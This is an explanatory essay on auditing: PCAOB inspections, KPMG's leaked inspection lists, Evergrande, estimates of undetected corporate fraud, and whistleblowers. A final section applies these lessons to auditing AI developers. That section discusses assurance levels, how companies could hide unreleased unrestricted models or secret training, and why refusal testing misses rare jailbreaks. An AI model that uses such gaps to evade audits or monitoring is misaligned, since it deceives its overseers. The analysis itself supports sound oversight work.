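Defenders of the present system reply that auditors already have strong reasons to be honest, because a firm known for approving false accounts will lose clients and face lawsuits. Arthur Andersen's collapse shows how severe the penalty can be. Bae and his co-authors suggest that these safeguards may explain why designation made so little difference in Korea. Their argument is more plausible for a global accounting firm than for a small pollution auditor.

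Gujarat's auditors had reputations too. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the accuracy of 17 audit firms that control plants had hired. A few were accurate. Plants that used more accurate firms received fewer costly penalties, and those firms also seemed to earn more, though the sample was too small to be sure. The researchers think that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide.

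However, 15 of the 17 firms reported less pollution on average than the backchecks found, and for seven of them the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Reputation had created a market for honest audits but had not eliminated dishonest ones, because dirty plants wanted auditors known for leniency. Liability has a similar weakness, because an auditor pays only if someone discovers the misstatement and wins in court or forces a settlement. Even then, the law may limit the damages, as Germany's cap did when EY was approving Wirecard's accounts.

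## Inspecting the auditors

Until 2002, America's large audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. After WorldCom collapsed the following summer, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The U.S. Sarbanes–Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002) makes a company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in internal controls. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, both officers must repay a year's bonuses. Because the officers certify only what they know, a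 dishonest executive can claim not to have known about a falsehood. HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act, and the jury acquitted him.

Managers must also assess the company's internal controls each year, and the auditor must report on that assessment. This can reveal a flaw before anyone exploits it. At WorldCom, an accountant could enter $560 million in the ledger without any supporting documents. An auditor should now report such a gap, even in a year when no one made a false entry, as a material weakness, which is a flaw that could let a material misstatement through.

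The Act bans auditors from selling audit clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems. They can still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it. The committee, made up of independent directors, now hires the auditor and sets its pay, much as the SEC recommended in 1940 after the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

Any firm that audits a listed company must register with the PCAOB, which writes the auditing standards, inspects the firms and can punish them. Most of its money comes from a fee on listed companies in proportion to their market value, so an audit firm can't choose its inspector or threaten to stop paying. The SEC, however, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

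### What happens in an inspection

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its *2026 Inspection Procedures* set out the steps:

1. Inspectors choose some of the firm's completed audits, and particular parts of each, such as revenue or inventory. They pick most audits because they look risky and the rest at random. The firm has no say in the choice.
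2. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work.
3. If something seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more papers. If they are still not satisfied, they send a written comment, which the firm can answer.
4. The board decides what to include in its report. The firm sees a draft and has 30 days to object, and it can ask the SEC to review the final version.

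Part I.A of the report lists the most serious findings, which are what people usually mean by "deficiencies". Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, its system for keeping its audits up to standard. The law keeps Part II secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to act, but clients may never hear about a serious weakness. In 2011 the PCAOB published its criticisms of Deloitte from an inspection four years earlier.

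A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence for it, though the accounts may still have been right. Suppose a company expects 2% of its customers not to pay, and the auditor accepts the figure without testing it. The audit is deficient even if exactly 2% fail to pay. The deficiency rate also can't be used to estimate how many of a firm's audits are bad, because inspectors deliberately look for risky ones.

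Audit firms often point out how rarely a deficiency leads to corrected accounts. According to an industry analysis published by NACD, an association of company directors, inspectors found 31% of audits deficient between 2009 and 2022 (1,451 of 4,668), but only 37 audits led to a major restatement. The article concludes that inspections confirm the auditor's opinion 99% of the time.

The absence of a restatement after a deficient audit doesn't show that the accounts were right, because a company restates its accounts only if somebody finds an error. WorldCom's 2001 accounts weren't restated until Cynthia Cooper's team found the false entries. PCAOB inspectors usually can't tell whether a company's accounts are right, because they can see the auditor's papers and the company's public filings but have no direct access to its managers or books. The figures do show that after most deficient audits,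 nobody later finds an error in the accounts.

### Do inspections improve audits?

The best evidence comes from outside the United States. Foreign companies that list their shares in New York need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some countries, including China, refused for years to let PCAOB inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. The two groups had behaved alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors subject to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

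Countries did not decide at random whether to admit the PCAOB, so something else may have changed in the ones that admitted it. But Lamoreaux found the improvement both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that didn't, so local reforms are less likely to explain it. Simon Fung and colleagues later found that inspected foreign auditors also did better work for clients with no American listing.

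Investors seem to value the inspections too. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* finds that, after their auditor received a report with no deficiencies, foreign companies raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets, compared with other companies. The effects were larger where no local regulator inspected auditors, as we would expect if investors learned something new from the report.

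In the United States, every auditor of a listed company is subject to inspection, so researchers have no similar group of exempt auditors for comparison. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, instead used year-to-year changes in what inspectors reported about each firm. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's work on internal controls, the firm began giving more clients an adverse opinion on their controls. DeFond and Lennox's 2015 draft reports that these clients really did have poor controls, which suggests that the firms weren't just protecting themselves. The draft also reports that the firms raised their fees.

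This result was not certain in advance, because market pressure alone would have given audit firms a reason to ignore the inspectors. DeFond and Lennox explain that an auditor who judges a client's controls inadequate is more likely to lose that client, while earlier studies had found little sign that American companies leave an auditor after a bad inspection report. The threat of punishment, or of having Part II published, may have mattered more to the firms.

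### Costs and paperwork

The internal-control rule is the most expensive part of the Act. Peter Iliev measured its cost by comparing companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, because only the larger ones had to comply at first. Audit fees roughly doubled for companies just above the threshold. These companies reported their earnings more cautiously, but the rule reduced the market value of small companies overall. Congress later exempted small companies from the auditor's part of the work. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that when a company lost its exemption, its audit fee typically rose by about $219,000, or 13%.

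Critics also say that inspections reward paperwork. An inspector sees what the auditor wrote down, so an hour spent documenting a test may improve the firm's inspection results more than an hour spent testing. The size of the file doesn't prove how much work the auditor did or whether it was any good.

Some evidence suggests that auditors work harder on the audits they expect to be inspected. Large audit firms run their own internal inspections, and Aobdia used confidential PCAOB data to study them in *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*. Partners could predict when the firm would inspect them and which of their audits it would choose, and their teams concentrated on those audits. The published paper, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, reports that teams returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating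 but worked harder on the same client after a bad one.

The client's accounts also improved somewhat in the inspection year, so some of the extra effort went beyond paperwork. That makes predictability a bigger problem than documentation, because an inspection that auditors can foresee improves the audits they expect to be inspected but does little for the others.

### How KPMG got the list

KPMG had a strong reason to want to know which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. In 2014 inspectors found deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits they examined. The next year the firm hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential material with him, including a list of KPMG audits due for inspection. Contacts still at the PCAOB, one of whom was hoping for a job at KPMG, supplied later lists.

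When KPMG received the 2016 list of audits chosen for inspection, it had already signed its opinions on them. But auditors then had 45 days to assemble their final papers, and KPMG staff used the time to review the chosen audits again and improve the files. In early 2017 a partner who learned of a new list reported it, and KPMG told the regulators and dismissed those involved.

With the list, KPMG could repair the chosen files and get a good report without improving its other audits, much as warehouse managers can cheat safely if they know the auditor won't visit them. Inspectors couldn't detect this from the files they read, because those files would be in order.

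KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 in a settlement that also covered a second kind of cheating. KPMG auditors had shared answers to training tests, including tests the SEC had ordered the firm to give after an earlier case. Some had changed the tests' settings to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

Staff at other firms cheated too. In 2022 EY paid $100 million after dozens of its staff cheated on the ethics exam for accountants and many more cheated on other courses. EY had also given the SEC the impression that it had no current problem with cheating, although it had just received a report of cheating. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty, because hundreds of staff, including the head of the audit practice, had shared answers. The PCAOB fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, EY and PwC a total of $8.5 million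 the following year.

Cheating on training tests shows that audit firms' records of their own quality can be false for years, even though auditors' job includes noticing when a client's records look too good. Inspectors rely partly on such records when they judge a firm's quality controls. The cheating doesn't show that the audits themselves are bad.

### Evergrande: going back to the building sites

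PwC audited Evergrande, a huge Chinese property developer, for more than a decade. In 2024 China's securities regulator found that the company's main subsidiary had overstated its revenue by 214 billion yuan in 2019, about half of the revenue it reported that year, and by 350 billion in 2020, nearly four-fifths. The subsidiary had recorded sales of flats before the flats were ready to hand over. PwC's mainland firm had approved the accounts for both years.

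An auditor can visit a block of flats to check whether it is finished, and PwC's files contained records of such visits. The regulator found that 88% of these records did not match the facts. Some properties that PwC had accepted as ready for buyers were still vacant land. The regulator also said that PwC had lost control of which sites went into its sample.

A PCAOB inspection might well have missed this, because a false note of a site visit looks much like a true one. The Chinese investigators checked the facts directly, as did the staff who repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. This costs far more than reading a file and would not work for every item in the accounts, but inspectors could do it for a few physical assets or bank balances in each inspection.

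In September 2024 the Chinese authorities suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months and took 441 million yuan (about $62 million) from it in fines and confiscated fees. The Hong Kong exchange delisted Evergrande in August 2025. Evergrande's liquidators had already sued PwC by then.

Evergrande had no American listing, so the PCAOB could not inspect its audit. But in 2022 the PCAOB gained access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, after Congress threatened to ban trading in companies whose auditors could not be inspected. The PCAOB found deficiencies in three of the first four audits it examined at PwC's Hong Kong firm and in all four at KPMG's mainland firm. These rates are not reliable estimates, because they come from only eight audits, mostly chosen for their risk, but they do suggest that work nobody had inspected was often poor.

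### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the proposal. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut the board's budget and staff. Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner, became the board's chairman in February 2026.

Punishments had already fallen sharply. In *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), the consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 28 cases over the conduct of audits that were completed in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five completed afterwards. More than 98% of that year's $17.6 million in penalties for such cases came before she left.

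In June, Logothetis set out plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*). Later that month, the board created a process for audit firms to ask it for guidance (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB makes firm consultation process*).

It has also weakened QC 1000, a new quality control standard that requires an audit firm to identify what could go wrong in its audits, take steps to prevent it and assess each year whether those steps are working. The previous board adopted the standard in 2024, and the PCAOB later postponed it by a year. In August 2026 it was still due to take effect on 15 December, according to Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*. In September the new board voted to ease the standard's requirements, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*.

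Meanwhile, the inspection results improved dramatically. The overall deficiency rate had risen from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023. It then fell to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

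| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its better inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The four largest firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, while the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. Kramer puts the odds of a fall this large by chance at about 1 in 14,000, so either the audits or the inspections must have changed. The board signed off the four reports up to nine weeks apart, with EY's last, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded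 the board to remove findings, but concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement is at least partly real. In September 2025, months before the new chairman took office, the acting chair, George Botic, was already confident that the large firms' rates would fall again (*Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, from Thomson Reuters). The rate at smaller American firms that the PCAOB inspects every year also fell, from 52% to 18%, and these firms have much less political influence. The rate at foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which would be odd if inspectors had gone easy on everyone. Audits probably did improve, but nobody outside the PCAOB can tell how much of the 2025 fall is due to better audits.

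Supporters of the looser approach can fairly argue that deficiencies seldom lead to corrected accounts, that firms pass the cost of extra documentation on to clients, and that a small audit firm doesn't need the same quality-control systems as Deloitte. If inspectors stopped pursuing gaps in paperwork and spent the time on evidence that could expose a fraud, audits might get cheaper and better. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, also sees the falling deficiency rates as a sign that firms are fixing problems found in earlier inspections (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026).

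But the studies of foreign auditors suggest that firms do better work when they expect an inspection, and the changes so far have mostly given firms less to fear. The SEC has cut the inspectors' budget and staff, penalties have nearly disappeared, and firms have more hope of getting a finding removed. None of these changes directs inspectors towards better evidence. The board also loosened its oversight before finding out why the results improved, and Logothetis says his staff are still investigating that. They could learn a good deal by giving experienced inspectors a mix of files from 2023 and 2025, with the dates and original findings removed, to grade by the same standard.

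## How much fraud goes undetected, and who finds it

Inspection reports show how carefully auditors worked, but not how many frauds they missed. Counting known frauds doesn't show this either, because some come to light only when they fail, as happened at Enron, WorldCom and Wirecard. If 3% of companies are found to have deceived investors, that could be nearly all the fraud or a small part of it.

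A researcher who knew what share of frauds come to light could work out what share of companies commit fraud. If 3% of companies are caught and a third of frauds come to light, then 3% ÷ 1/3 = 9% of companies are committing fraud, and two-thirds of them go undetected. The total is 6% if half of frauds come to light, and 30% if a tenth do.

### Arthur Andersen's former clients

Arthur Andersen's collapse let researchers estimate the share of fraud that goes undetected. About a fifth of large American listed companies had used Andersen in 2001 and had to find another auditor. The new auditors had good reason to distrust accounts that Andersen had approved, and reporters and short sellers were looking for frauds like Enron's among its former clients. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at companies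 that had other auditors.

In a hypothetical example, a group of 1,000 former Andersen clients and a group of 1,000 other companies each have 90 frauds. If extra scrutiny exposes all 90 in the first group and ordinary checks expose 30 in the second, the ordinary detection rate is 30/90, or a third. Someone who knows only how many frauds were exposed in each group can calculate the same rate, as long as the two groups had equal amounts of fraud.

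Dyck and his co-authors compared companies with more than $750 million in assets, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the scrutiny that followed could not have deterred anyone from starting this misconduct. They used four measures, and the counts below follow from their published totals and ratios.

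| Misconduct that came to light | 353 former Andersen clients | 2,404 other companies | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged securities fraud exposed through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in investors' lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

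The researchers trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor has a good chance of finding false accounts but little chance of discovering, say, that a client has been fixing prices and hiding it from investors. Together these two rows give a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

Between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were at any given time committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated detection rate for accounting problems, gives the paper's main estimate that about 10% were committing one (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). The same calculation suggests that 41% were misstating their accounts in some way, though many of those misstatements were much less serious than fraud. The lawsuits used to count alleged frauds cover more than accounting problems, and using the 47% detection rate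 estimated for the lawsuits themselves would lower the 10% estimate to about 7%.

### Were Andersen's clients typical?

Suppose Andersen's clients had 90 frauds per thousand companies and other companies had 45. Investigators would still find 90 per thousand among Andersen's clients and 30 per thousand among the others, so the method would still give a detection rate of one-third, even though the true rate would be two-thirds. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies.

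Dyck and his co-authors found no sign of extra fraud among Andersen's clients from 1998 to 2000. Some of their measures are weak evidence because they count only misconduct that was later discovered, and a lax auditor might both permit more fraud and leave more of it hidden. The better evidence comes from statistical scores based on signs of manipulation in the accounts themselves, such as the money customers owe a company growing faster than its sales. Andersen's clients scored no worse on these.

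The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. Corrected accounts and SEC cases were then about equally common in the two groups, so Andersen's former clients don't seem to have been unusually dishonest. But these companies had used new auditors for several years by then, so the comparison can't show whether Andersen had been unusually permissive.

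The first row's estimate also depends on a small number of cases. With two fewer frauds among Andersen's former clients, it would have been 41% instead of 29%. Leaving out communications and transport, a sector where Andersen had an unusual number of clients, raises it to 59%. The second row's estimate is much steadier, at 36% without that sector. However, corrected accounts aren't necessarily fraudulent. A new auditor may reject a judgement that another accountant would have accepted, especially when the blame falls on a firm that no longer exists. If this happened often, the comparison exaggerates how much misconduct normally stays hidden.

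Other weaknesses probably make the estimate of hidden fraud too low. About a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their audit partner to a new firm, and some frauds must have survived the scrutiny. If investigators had found only 60 of the 90 frauds in the example, the apparent detection rate would be a half, and the estimate of total fraud would fall from 9% to 6%. Regulators and other auditors also became more suspicious of all companies after Enron, which made the two groups more alike.

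An earlier draft of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put the detection rate at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. Other methods put that share at anywhere from about 10% upwards, depending on what counts as misconduct. In one survey, finance chiefs estimated that about 18% of companies misrepresent their performance, but the question was about discretion within the accounting rules, which isn't fraud. It is fairly well established that a good deal of misreporting stays hidden, but the figure of two-thirds is much less certain.

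The paper's estimate that fraud costs American shareholders $830 billion a year is even less reliable. It assumes that a company loses 25% of its market value if someone exposes the fraud and 10.9% if nobody does, for a weighted average of 15.6%. With 10% of companies committing fraud, the annual loss is about 1.6% of the whole market's value. The paper then applies that rate to 2021 share prices, as though nothing had changed since 2005, including the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

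### Who exposes fraud

Auditors expose only a small part of the fraud that comes to light. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) read roughly 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers 14.5%, stock analysts about 14%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, the SEC 7%, and banks none.

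These shares depend on who gets the credit. The researchers credited whoever first set events in motion, so credit for Enron went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition and not to Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive whom the press called the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the journalist would get the credit. The researchers credited short sellers whenever bets against a company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before the news, even if someone else announced it, so the short sellers' share may be too high.

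The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from around the world. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15% of the frauds, and external auditors only a few per cent.

The two studies cover mostly different kinds of fraud. About 90% of the ACFE cases involved someone stealing or misusing an employer's assets, only 6% involved false financial statements, and the median loss was $104,000. A theft of that size is immaterial at a large company, and an external auditor has no duty to look for it. The ACFE figures are therefore weak evidence of how well auditors detect false accounts. But employees were important in detecting fraud in both samples, which makes that finding more convincing.

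### What the finders know and what they risk

Employees often learn about a fraud by doing their jobs, as Diana Henze did at HealthSouth. A short seller has to piece it together from public documents, but expects to profit. Dyck and colleagues found that the people with the best information often had the most to lose by reporting it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

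Auditors have access to a company's records, but half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in other ways. The auditors who exposed fraud didn't win noticeably more business elsewhere. Journalists who broke a fraud story did better. Within a year, 18% had moved to a better job, compared with 10% of similar colleagues, though the first group included only 17 journalists. Bigger stories also bring journalists more prestige. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger penalties, journalists' share of discoveries rose from 13% to 24%, so smaller companies probably can't expect much attention from the press.

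Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the 2002 reforms. The researchers think the stricter fraud standard, SAS 99, may explain this. But new auditors were also going through the accounts of Andersen's former clients in those years, so some of the rise may have been temporary.

Short sellers often notice trouble well before the public does. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou found that bets against companies later accused of misreporting typically grew for 19 months before the news broke. Heavier short selling was also associated with faster discovery, although short sellers may prefer frauds that are easier to spot.

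### Paying whistleblowers

Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample from 1996 to 2004, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries. In the three cases that had paid out, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

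Suppose an employee expects to lose $1 million in future earnings by reporting fraud, and sees a 15% chance that the government will win the case and pay the employee a fifth of what it recovers. If it would recover $50 million, the expected reward is $1.5 million, so reporting is financially worthwhile. If it would recover only $5 million, the expected reward is $150,000, and the employee has a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

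The difference between 41% and 14% persisted when the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. They also found that a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care than in other industries, so rewards don't seem to have encouraged baseless claims. But the percentages work out to only about 17 health-care cases. Health-care fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to see, since it often involves false bills that many people handle.

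In a 2010 summary of the research, Dyck, Morse and Zingales recommended similar rewards for reporting corporate fraud in general. Congress introduced them that July in the Dodd-Frank Act, under which the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee later compared companies that the new rewards affected with companies whose employees could already claim rewards under state laws. They estimated that accounting fraud became less likely at the newly affected companies, which suggests that rewards can prevent fraud as well as expose it.

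### First Brands

First Brands, a privately owned American supplier of car parts, went bankrupt in September 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, the company's founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward deceived lenders with fake collateral, misleading financial statements and assets pledged two or three times. Both brothers pleaded not guilty in February 2026. Investment Executive's *First Brands' execs charged with fraud* reports that another former executive, Peter Brumbergs, has pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors.

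In the summer of 2025 First Brands tried unsuccessfully to refinance about $6 billion of debt. BDO USA audited the company, but some investors wanted more than BDO's opinion. Investors were worried about First Brands' practice of raising cash from customers' unpaid invoices, and the company had to seek a report on its earnings from another accounting firm (Burrows, in *First Brands' Refi on Pause Over Skepticism of Finances*).

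The investment firm Apollo had been betting against First Brands' debt for at least a year, at considerable cost, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apollo Has Short Position Against Debt of First Brands Group* (2025). Other investors learned of the bet from the *Financial Times* on 12 September, and the price of one large First Brands loan fell from about 95 cents on the dollar to the mid-80s. Three days later, First Brands stopped passing on customers' payments to a fund that had invested $715 million in its invoices (Bloomberg Law's *Jefferies Fund Has $715 Million in First Brands' Trade Debt* (2025)).

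Some lenders had been suspicious too. One told ION Analytics that the numbers "were always too good to be true", but investors had kept lending because the interest was attractive. Apollo's bet shows that it thought First Brands might default, not that it had discovered a fraud. Apollo also had to arrange a special contract to make the bet, because First Brands was private and had no listed shares to sell short.

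### Frauds that never happen

Auditors can fairly say that these counts leave out much of their best work. If an auditor makes a client correct a false figure before publication, there is nothing left to expose, and a manager who expects the auditor to find a false entry may never make it. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see frauds that were stopped early or deterred.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies would publish false accounts if nobody audited them. Audits deter 150 of these companies, and auditors make another 60 correct their figures, which leaves 90 frauds. If 30 of those come to light and auditors expose three of the 30, auditors get credit for three frauds, although they prevented 210. But auditors could also expose three frauds if only 90 companies had been tempted and audits had prevented nothing.

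There is some direct evidence that auditors correct accounts before publication. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang obtained Chinese companies' profit figures from before and after their audits, and found that the auditors' changes made the figures better at predicting later profit. This finding doesn't show how many of the corrected errors were deliberate.

Deterrence is harder to measure, because someone has to find out how much cheating happened without relying on the auditors. Benjamin Olken did this for road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. He told some villages, chosen at random, that government auditors would definitely check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the roads should have cost. In villages that weren't warned, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. The warning reduced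 this by about eight percentage points, so it deterred a good deal of theft, but most of it continued. Project leaders in the warned villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which was harder for an auditor to object to.

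## Audits of companies that build AI

A company that releases a new AI model usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for and what safeguards it added. Outsiders can rarely check whether the card is accurate. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares AI developers' published safety plans to the income figures Walmart would report if the law required them but nobody audited them.

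In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out how auditors with access to confidential information could check such claims at "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best. Their plan covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or hope to insure against their failures, so they could gain if audits became common.

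### What the plan borrows from finance

In the plan, a system card corresponds to a company's financial statements, because managers write it and the auditor checks it. Safety measures, security measures and records of how the company used its computers correspond to internal controls. An auditor would therefore check whether the card is true and whether anyone at the company could release a model without running the tests that company policy requires. The auditor would also judge the company against laws and good industry practice, because otherwise a company could pass by claiming only that it had thought about safety.

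Brundage and colleagues treat financial auditing as a warning too. They say Enron and Wirecard show what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients, and that Andersen was in a position to audit work it had helped design. The point about Andersen's own work fits Enron well, but the point about revenue doesn't, because Enron mattered far more to the partners who audited it than to Andersen's total revenue. Dependence on fees also doesn't explain why EY accepted a trustee's letters about Wirecard's cash without a reply from the bank. An AI auditor who relies on logs that the developer selected and copied is in much the same position as EY, even if the auditor is financially independent.

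They also conclude that audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. AI auditors should therefore either state that their audits don't cover some kinds of deception or get much deeper access than financial auditors normally have.

### Four levels of assurance

The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this choice explicit. The dates in the table are estimates from January 2026 of when each level could be ready.

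| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Can it detect deliberate deception? | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, through an interface like the one customers use, and a few internal documents | No | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff interviews | Some cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
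| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and logs, and any decision the auditor wants to examine | Most of it | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and inspections at short notice | Yes, any that matters | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for both assume large investments that had not yet begun. Very roughly, they expect an AAL-1 audit to cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

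The lower levels provide less assurance than the word "audit" suggests. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that auditors spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Many readers would take this to mean that the system can't, which is another example of the expectation gap. An auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the parts examined are typical of the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, and both assumptions were false at WorldCom and HealthSouth.

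### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An audit can also mislead when nobody lies. Suppose auditors spend three months trying to make a company's chatbot write malicious software, and it always refuses. Meanwhile, the company's engineers use a stronger, unreleased model that has no such restrictions and can run programs on the company's servers. The auditors are right about the chatbot, but a customer or regulator who concludes from this that the company is safe makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, treating one part as if it represented the whole. Andersen did something similar at WorldCom when it checked only authorised construction projects.

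Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies. It has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do that work itself, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

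The plan's remedy is to audit the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computers and how it makes decisions. Each audit's conclusions would expire once the system had changed enough to make them unreliable.

### Which safety claims can an outsider confirm?

A company's bank balance is easy to audit because the bank, an outside party, can confirm it, everyone measures it in the same units, and accounting standards define what counts as cash. The table shows whether some claims an AI developer might make meet the same three conditions.

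| Claim | Who outside could confirm it? | Common unit? | Settled standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent group tested this model | The group | Not needed | No, the terms vary by contract |
| We used this much computing power to train it | The cloud provider, if the company rents its computers | Yes | Not yet |
| We protect customers' data | Nobody fully, though hired testers can try to break in | No | Yes, for ordinary security |
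| We followed our own release policy | Nobody | Not needed | Only the policy itself |
| The model can't help a novice make a weapon | Nobody, but an auditor can test the model | No | No |
| We have no dangerous models you haven't seen | Nobody | Only partly | No |

In an audit of an AI developer, computing power is the closest equivalent to money. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 3 million chip-days. Its records show 1.8 million for training the model under audit, 1 million for serving customers, and 150,000 for repairs and idle time, which leaves 50,000 unexplained. If the records are right, any secret training on those chips used less than 3% as much computing power as the declared training. Brundage and colleagues hope to use this kind of accounting to limit what a company could hide. But the company might have other chips, and some dangerous acts need almost no computing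 power, such as an employee switching off a safety filter or carrying out a stolen model on a USB stick.

A second team can retest claims about what a model can't do, much as engineers in Gujarat measured the same chimneys twice. Many figures in company accounts can't be rechecked this way. But failing to find a danger is weak evidence that it isn't there. Suppose auditors send a model 300 harmful requests, chosen at random from those that criminals might try, and it refuses them all. If one request in a thousand would succeed, the auditors had a 74% chance of missing every such request (0.999³⁰⁰), yet a million attempts would produce about a thousand successes. Criminals also look for wording that works and share it, rather than choosing requests at random.

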